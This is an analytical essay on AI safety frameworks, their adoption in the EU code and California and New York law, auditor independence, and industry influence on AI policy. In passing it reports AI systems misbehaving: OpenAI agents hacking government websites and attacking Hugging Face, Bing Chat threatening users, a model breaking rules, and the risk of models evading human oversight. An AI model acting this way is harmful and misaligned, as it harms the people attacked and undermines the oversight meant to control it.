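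A week after Anthropic's policy came out, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained what a good policy should contain. A developer should state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue (limits), which safeguards it needs to contain the risk (protections) and how it will detect danger early (evaluation). It should also say whether it will pause if its safeguards fall behind (response) and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments (accountability).

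According to METR, if a model could walk would-be terrorists through biology protocols, its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and have security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model. The developer should not deploy the model, even internally, if it could not prevent this misuse, and it should stop developing models with such skills until it could prevent theft.

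Governments had some part in the idea too. Anthropic loosely modelled its danger levels on the American government's biosafety levels, which tell laboratories how to handle dangerous germs. METR's first footnote links to a California state senator's press release and a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, which both discussed responsible scaling. Politicians were therefore interested at about the same time as the first lab.

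METR wrote that these policies were a first step for labs, "rather than designed for policymakers", and were not a substitute for regulation. It reworded that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that METR seemed to be offering the policies as a substitute. But METR also hoped the policies would be a testbed for later rules, and that regulators could hire the people who had run them. It expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

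METR wanted safety frameworks to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to be concerned. But under a framework, development continues unless a test shows danger, whereas supporters of a moratorium would stop development until it was shown to be safe. A government that adopts a framework decides this question against them. The compromise also depends on tests that give early warning, and METR conceded that the science behind them was very new.

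### Sixteen companies in Seoul

Britain took up the idea within weeks. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) keeps most of METR's five parts. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they chose them, and not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", a government role that METR's outline had not specified. Each company still set its own thresholds and judged whether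 a model had crossed them.

In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), METR's founder Beth Barnes praised the agreement on "red lines", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed out that her company already had a framework. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

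The promises were voluntary, and many companies were slow to keep them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies had joined the original 16, but only 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025. At least eight were about ten months past the deadline. Of the 12 frameworks, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, although the Seoul text covered both.

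### What the laws kept and dropped

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them one way to meet those duties. The code contains the closest match between a company clause and an official one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for each danger level before training any model at the level below, so that it would always know what to look for next. The code requires signatories to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached.

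The code also requires the tiers to be measurable. That is stricter than part of Anthropic's original text, which placed a model in the next level if it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Two honest testers could disagree about what counts as substantial. (For a model's ability to copy itself, Anthropic did set a number, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.)

California's SB 53 is less strict about thresholds but stricter about honesty. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. A company could satisfy much of this by describing what it already does. But it must also comply with its own framework, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages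 that risk.

| Subject | Anthropic's policy (2023) | EU code (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company, but they must be measurable | The company |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | Do not proceed until the company judges the risk acceptable | No duty to stop |
| Outside testing | Expert testing for the more dangerous models | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The company describes its approach |
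| Force | A public promise | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Legal duty |

California therefore dropped the pause, the part of the original idea that could cost a lab the most. It also lowered the threshold for catastrophic harm. Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

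The law adds some duties that were not in the early company policies. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These risks include a model evading human oversight.

All these texts concentrate on the same few dangers. METR found that the most common subjects in company frameworks were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's first policy left bias and misinformation to the company's other work. The most bitter dispute in drafting the EU code was over whether it should also exclude them.

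### How the EU wrote its code

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the European Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to draft the code, and that some 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops. The experts chaired four working groups, and Bengio led the one on technical safeguards. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the drafters as independent. The labs did not write the text, but they met with the drafters in sessions that other participants could not attend.

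Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, reports that the chairs held workshops that only model providers could attend. Fifteen American companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, were invited, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations attended larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted for the ones they liked and could not unmute themselves. Unnamed participants said they never received the minutes of the providers' workshops, which the organisers had promised to share. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One group said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

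A Commission spokesman replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to believe if some of the channels were open only to model providers. A better defence would have been that the providers needed separate meetings because they knew which tests were practical and had to decide whether to sign. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google also complained, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

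The second draft required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. In lobbying papers that the campaigners obtained, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for this assessment to become optional. The third draft made it optional. This is better evidence of influence than a list of meetings, because the companies made the request first and the text then changed to match it.

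It still isn't proof. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters made the change because they thought that the makers of the many products built on a general-purpose model should answer for human rights violations. The Trump administration was also pressing the Commission to weaken its rules, and the Commission wanted to look friendly to business.

ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the law. The final code partly addressed their objections. It left fundamental rights off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must also draw up their own list of other risks that could be systemic. A company that prefers not to identify discrimination as one of those risks has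 some room to leave it out.

The companies had bargaining power because the code was voluntary. One civil society representative feared that the code would be "a joke" if the providers refused to sign, and expected the Commission to make enough concessions to get them to sign. Meta refused anyway. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that when the code came out in July 2025, the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, urged companies to adopt it because it was "aligned with their needs", meaning those of AI stakeholders in general. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the text, according to the newspaper Dawn.

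Access was apparently still unequal near the end of drafting. On 30 June, ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised how inclusive the process was but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. A lab can assign a team to such a process, while some charities had only one or two people for all of it.

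*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the campaigners also announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about two contractors that helped the Commission run the drafting. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while it worked on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The contractors mostly organised meetings, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A careless or biased summary could have removed an argument before any chair read it. Nobody has produced an example of this, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

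The drafters' choices were hard to undo. When a member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempted companies from part of the Act's duty to record energy use, the Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

### California starts again

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to follow a safety protocol and report incidents. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting several, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing lab, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

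Newsom then turned to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. None worked for a lab, but Li was running World Labs, an AI company she had co-founded, and had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune* before the veto. Chayes had spent more than 20 years at Microsoft, and Cuéllar had publicly welcomed the Seoul commitments as "central" to strengthening governance.

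These ties do not discredit the group's June 2025 report, which favoured more openness from developers, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. A group hostile to regulation would be unlikely to have recommended all of these. But the governor had just vetoed the bill, and choosing one of its public critics to help lead work on its replacement made a return to the stricter version less likely.

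SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, adopts key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The bill was sponsored by three advocacy groups rather than by the labs: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government.

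Anthropic gave up little by supporting the law, since it had already been publishing a framework for two years. The law would put more pressure on competitors that had promised less. This gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, but the public also benefits if a careless lab has to do what a more careful one already does.

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, similarly required large developers to put a written safety and security protocol in place before deploying a model and to publish a redacted copy (New York State Senate). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the Seoul commitments, the EU code, and the California and New York laws share the same main elements, including published protocols, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. They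 differ more on details such as incident reporting, where New York gives companies 72 hours, while California and the EU vary the deadline with the incident's severity.

METR has also helped companies comply. Its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that draws on the EU code and SB 53, and companies can adapt it. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and it also compares them, drafts them and, under contract to the Commission, helps look for models that might evade control. METR is not a lab, and its work is careful. But a mistake in its original idea could go unchallenged at each of these stages because nobody involved would have reason to question it.

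### When Anthropic loosened its own policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced this commitment with a promise of regular risk reports and a published roadmap for the company's safety work. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

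A serious argument for the change is that if one careful lab stops and the others go on, the most capable models will come from the less careful ones. METR had allowed for this in 2023, when it thought a developer might continue if the risk from competitors was unacceptable and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. An exception that depends on the size of a company's lead is much easier to use than one that requires such an embarrassing admission, because hardly any company has a significant lead in a close race.

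California's law had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent the change. It requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the state does not have to approve either. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the state may never have been able to enforce the pause.

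Laws of this kind can even encourage companies to promise less, because a company that writes less ambitious commitments into its legal framework is less likely to be penalised for breaking them. The ban on false statements also makes it risky to leave a public promise in place when the company no longer intends to honour it. This could explain a change like Anthropic's, although the reported reason was competition. On balance the ban is still useful, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure falsely reassures governments.

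The EU code offers more protection. Anthropic had signed it, and rewriting its own policy did not end that commitment. Signatories may not go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. They make that judgment themselves, using criteria they wrote, but the AI Office can question it and has been able to fine them since August 2026.

### Who picks the auditor

Outside judgment matters more when companies write their own thresholds and can revise them, but SB 53 does little to provide it. A developer must describe how it uses third parties and report how far they were involved in its assessments, so it could lawfully report that they were barely involved. The EU code goes further by requiring independent evaluators in many cases, but the company appoints them and normally pays them. The AI Office can also hire its own evaluators.

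State lawmakers have since turned to audits. SB 315 in Illinois adds an audit requirement, and California has moved towards a registry of auditors. A registry can exclude firms that lack the skills or have obvious conflicts of interest. The main conflict remains if developers can choose and pay their own auditors from the registry, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Financial audits have the same problem. To address it, the state could assign the auditors and developers could pay into a common fund that covers the fees.

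Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company is to hire its own external auditor, so it both selects and pays the firm that checks it. The accord also provides for a committee of the company's board. An official on the task force suggested having the auditor report to that committee. This might protect the auditor from the managers whose work it checks, but the directors answer to the same shareholders as the managers. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked its audit could end the arrangement without breaking any law.

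Under *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, licensed independent organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. This would fill the biggest gap in California's law, which requires a company to follow its framework but doesn't require anyone to judge whether the framework is good enough. Auditors would also risk losing their licences, as well as their clients.

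Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab, could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Dario Amodei proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever other labs did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and watch how staff use it before release. California's law relies on the company's own summaries for information about that stage. The AI safety institutes usually see a model only when its developer is ready to share it.

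Because the September pledges are voluntary, Anthropic and OpenAI decide which embedded evaluators to admit and can ask them to leave. If the companies also pay the evaluators, they will be contractors with better access. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The government would choose them and pay their salaries, if it could find people with the right skills.

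## Studies of industry influence on AI policy

Individual hearings and laws cannot show how common industry influence on AI policy is. Some researchers have studied it more generally by interviewing policy experts or collecting news reports. They have shown that companies have many ways to influence officials, but it is much harder to tell from this work how often the companies succeed, or whether the public is worse off when they do.

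### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues sorted industry influence into 15 mechanisms in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed each expert a table of mechanisms and asked whether anything was missing, then which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy.

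| Mechanism | Interviews that raised it | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win the AI race; drawing attention to text and image generators and away from police or military uses |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings for policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research; promoting academics who already agree with the company |
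| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses of AI |

These figures count opinions, and an expert who said that companies steer the agenda might have seen it happen or heard about it from colleagues. Showing people a list of mechanisms probably also prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues found their experts through lists, searches and referrals, not at random. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so no one from a lab could dispute the answers. Fifteen out of 17 is good evidence that people who follow AI policy worry about agenda-setting, but it does not measure how much of it happens.

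Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Only three discussed the older idea that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors, and two of those three doubted that it applied to AI. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might not have agreed on what a captured policy would look like.

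One former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who knew about cybercrime. The witnesses gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. Legislators who question a lab's researchers also have trouble telling the two apart, because both come from the same knowledgeable person.

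Wei and colleagues also cite figures showing that in 2023 industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, and that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Both shares are higher than industry's share of the Senate witnesses in Leach's study, even when industry is counted broadly, so public witness lists may understate how much officials hear from companies. But both figures cover many companies besides the labs, and neither shows how many of the people involved were researchers.

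### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of industry influence and found 249 instances in 100 news articles.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 news stories about AI regulation that they had been sharing in a private forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "summit" in the headline, picked out 181 that looked relevant, and sampled 75.

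The figure of 249 is therefore not a rate, because it has no denominator, such as all the decisions governments made about AI in a given period, including those in which companies lost or took no interest. The choice of articles also greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 stories the researchers had shared with each other, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters stories.

The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and their lists of mechanisms initially matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, the lists had nothing in common. The two readers then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This method is reasonable, but another team could easily have reached a different total.

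Some of the 27 mechanisms have little to do with influencing policy. For example, the count includes companies ignoring copyright law, which is different from shaping it. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a recommendation that would need stronger evidence than these counts.

The coders' record of the arguments in the articles is more useful. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Others appealed to the national interest or to competitiveness. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI could cause a catastrophe, even though one of the search periods included the Bletchley summit. The coders were looking for arguments that justified capture, so they may not have counted a lab's warning as one.

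### Demanding more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* uses examples rather than measurements to argue that companies could delay regulation by controlling the evidence. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a defect can help the other side in court. A company that follows this advice will have less to disclose even if it later decides to be open.

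If officials insist on strong evidence before they act, companies benefit from gaps in the evidence that they helped create. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by emphasising scientific doubt. Undisclosed industry ties make this harder to notice. One article that left out five authors' industry ties later added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not identify them.

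*Pitfalls* sensibly argues that although uncertainty can be a reason to postpone rules that limit what companies may do with AI, it is also a reason to require companies to document their tests and report incidents, which would reduce the uncertainty.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies denied that their product killed people, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that theirs might become a threat to humanity.

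### Three incompatible charges

Critics who accuse the labs of regulatory capture may mean quite different things.

| Charge | What a lab would tell officials | Rules it would want |
|---|---|---|
| It exaggerates catastrophe | The danger is extreme and close | Strict and expensive ones that smaller competitors cannot afford |
| It understates danger | The risks are speculative or under control | None that would interrupt its work |
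| It wants weak regulation | Whatever suits the audience | Voluntary promises, or rules it already follows |

Critics who say AI labs want to frighten officials should expect the labs to volunteer their worst test results, while critics who say the labs want to keep building should expect them to leave those results out. If a critic treats alarming and reassuring testimony as equally good proof of manipulation, no testimony could contradict the critic's theory.

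A lab could warn about AI in general while vouching for its own models, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did in his 2023 Senate testimony. Officials should therefore pay particular attention to what a lab says about a model it is about to release.

Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. It also reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for binding laws on 30 November 2026, Sacks replied that big labs could absorb the costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that safety advocates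 worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

Sacks's argument is weaker against a law like California's, which puts its main duties on large developers, than against rules that apply to every developer. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Wei and colleagues caution that business figures sometimes complain of regulatory capture when doing so serves their interests.

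### What OpenAI and Anthropic gain from warning people

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026), an Associated Press analysis, examines what the two companies gain by calling their own products dangerous. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and congressional elections were weeks away. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the labs were using safety to present themselves as the safest investment and to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Gary Marcus had said in June that their talk of slowing down looked to him like marketing before a share sale.

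These are plausible motives, but neither man offered evidence from inside the companies. A company can also profit from a warning that is true.

Two former government evaluators made more specific criticisms. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American testing centre CAISI, said the companies were setting their own terms for audits and choosing their own auditors instead of asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. Andrew Strait, who had recently left the British AI Security Institute, pointed out that AI, unlike aviation or finance, has no universal standards for safety testing. Without such standards, a lab that picks its auditor can also influence what counts as a pass.

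Stosz was too harsh if he was describing the companies' position in general, since both had asked for a stronger CAISI. His criticism fits the September pledges better, because they let each lab choose its evaluators. Stosz also has an interest here, since he now works for Transluce, which has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and could get more work if outside evaluation grew. But he questioned whether evaluators inside a lab could stay independent, and Transluce had just revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Transluce probably would not have revealed this if it cared only about its next contract.

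Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from existing dangers, including military AI systems that help kill people. Her objection is about emphasis, so it could be right even if the labs describe the more distant risks accurately.

Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks the existential risks are real. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political pressure that could have led to something useful. Unlike Sacks, who fears that the warnings will lead to burdensome laws, Kokotajlo fears that they will take the place of laws. At the end of November, his view fitted events better, since Congress had passed no new laws in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. But Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax", so the lack of laws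 is weak evidence of what the labs wanted.

The companies' next proposals are harder to reconcile with Kokotajlo's view. On 30 November, Amodei suggested mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These measures could cost both companies a lot if Congress adopted them.

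According to an Arabic-language report, Sada El-Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Amodei also wanted liability for harm caused by AI to depend on fault. This rule would save AI companies money, since a company such as Anthropic would not have to pay for harm it had taken proper care to prevent. There are respectable arguments for the rule, but legislators should not adopt it just because it came in the same essay as a warning about human survival.

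### The Security Council hears from the labs

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei presented their warnings to the United Nations Security Council. Yoshua Bengio and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue also spoke, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that if AI was to be democratic, labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

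Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei had more detailed requests: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. France and China both called for stronger regulation. The United States, where the companies are based, was the least receptive of the governments quoted. It opposed a global regulator, and its representative, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to develop their own expertise instead.

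Delangue gave the council firsthand evidence, because OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He said Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than American ones, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He concluded that the world needed more open-source AI. That conclusion suits Hugging Face's business, but the incident also shows that safeguards can hinder people defending themselves, which the council would not have learned from Altman and Amodei alone.

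Bengio agreed that the dangers were "real and imminent", but he told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race was a product of the companies' own choices. Governments can therefore believe the companies about the risk without accepting the race as a reason to continue.

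At the same meeting, Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe. His promise to the council sounded unconditional, but in June Anthropic had proposed a temporary global pause only on condition that no competitor used it to get ahead. Governments could reasonably ask him what Anthropic would do if a competitor refused to slow down.

### The case for listening to the labs

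The labs' defenders can best argue that the labs have evidence nobody else has, and that governments would learn of dangers later if they ignored it. This argument does not require the companies to be selfless. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Only Anthropic could have reported what its unreleased models had done, though outside experts could assess the result.

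Some of the companies' decisions also slowed their own work. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, a long delay when competitors release new models every month or two. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warnings without the delays. Most of these claims come from the companies themselves, and an outside audit would make them more convincing.

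Lab researchers also disagree among themselves. Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting. Executives preparing to sell shares are unlikely to have asked their staff to express such views. People in the wider industry also disagree publicly. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for example, has complained of too much alarmism.

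Scientists outside the labs have similar fears. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for example, asked the Senate for stricter rules than Anthropic's Dario Amodei did. This makes it hard to dismiss the fear of losing control of AI as something the labs invented to sell products. It is weaker support for claims about particular new models, which outside scientists can rarely test.

Together these points are a strong reason to take the labs' warnings seriously, especially those that go against a lab's own interests. They give much less support to the labs' reassurances, since a company has an obvious reason to call its own product safe. Internal dissent of the kind Axios reported makes such claims less believable.

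### How to tell advice from capture

Sound advice and successful manipulation can look the same when labs, government testers and professors all agree and officials follow their advice. The cases worth studying are those where a lab's advice conflicts with good independent evidence.

Suppose a lab persuades a government to require an expensive test, and independent researchers then show that a cheaper one catches more dangerous models. If officials change the rule, they were using the lab as a source and have found a better source. It would be capture if the lab lobbied to keep its test and officials agreed without a good reason, letting dangerous models through. The same distinction applies to a lab's reassurances. OpenAI and the British institute gave very different impressions of how often GPT-6 Astra breaks rules, so an official who relied only on OpenAI's figures would need to explain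 why.

Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. If Congress drafts a bill that lets the government block a training run, Anthropic's private comments on the draft will be better evidence of the company's position than Amodei's essay. Anthropic might defend the clause even if it could delay its own next model. It might also praise the clause in public while asking congressional staff to weaken it, and nobody outside would know unless Congress published the comments.
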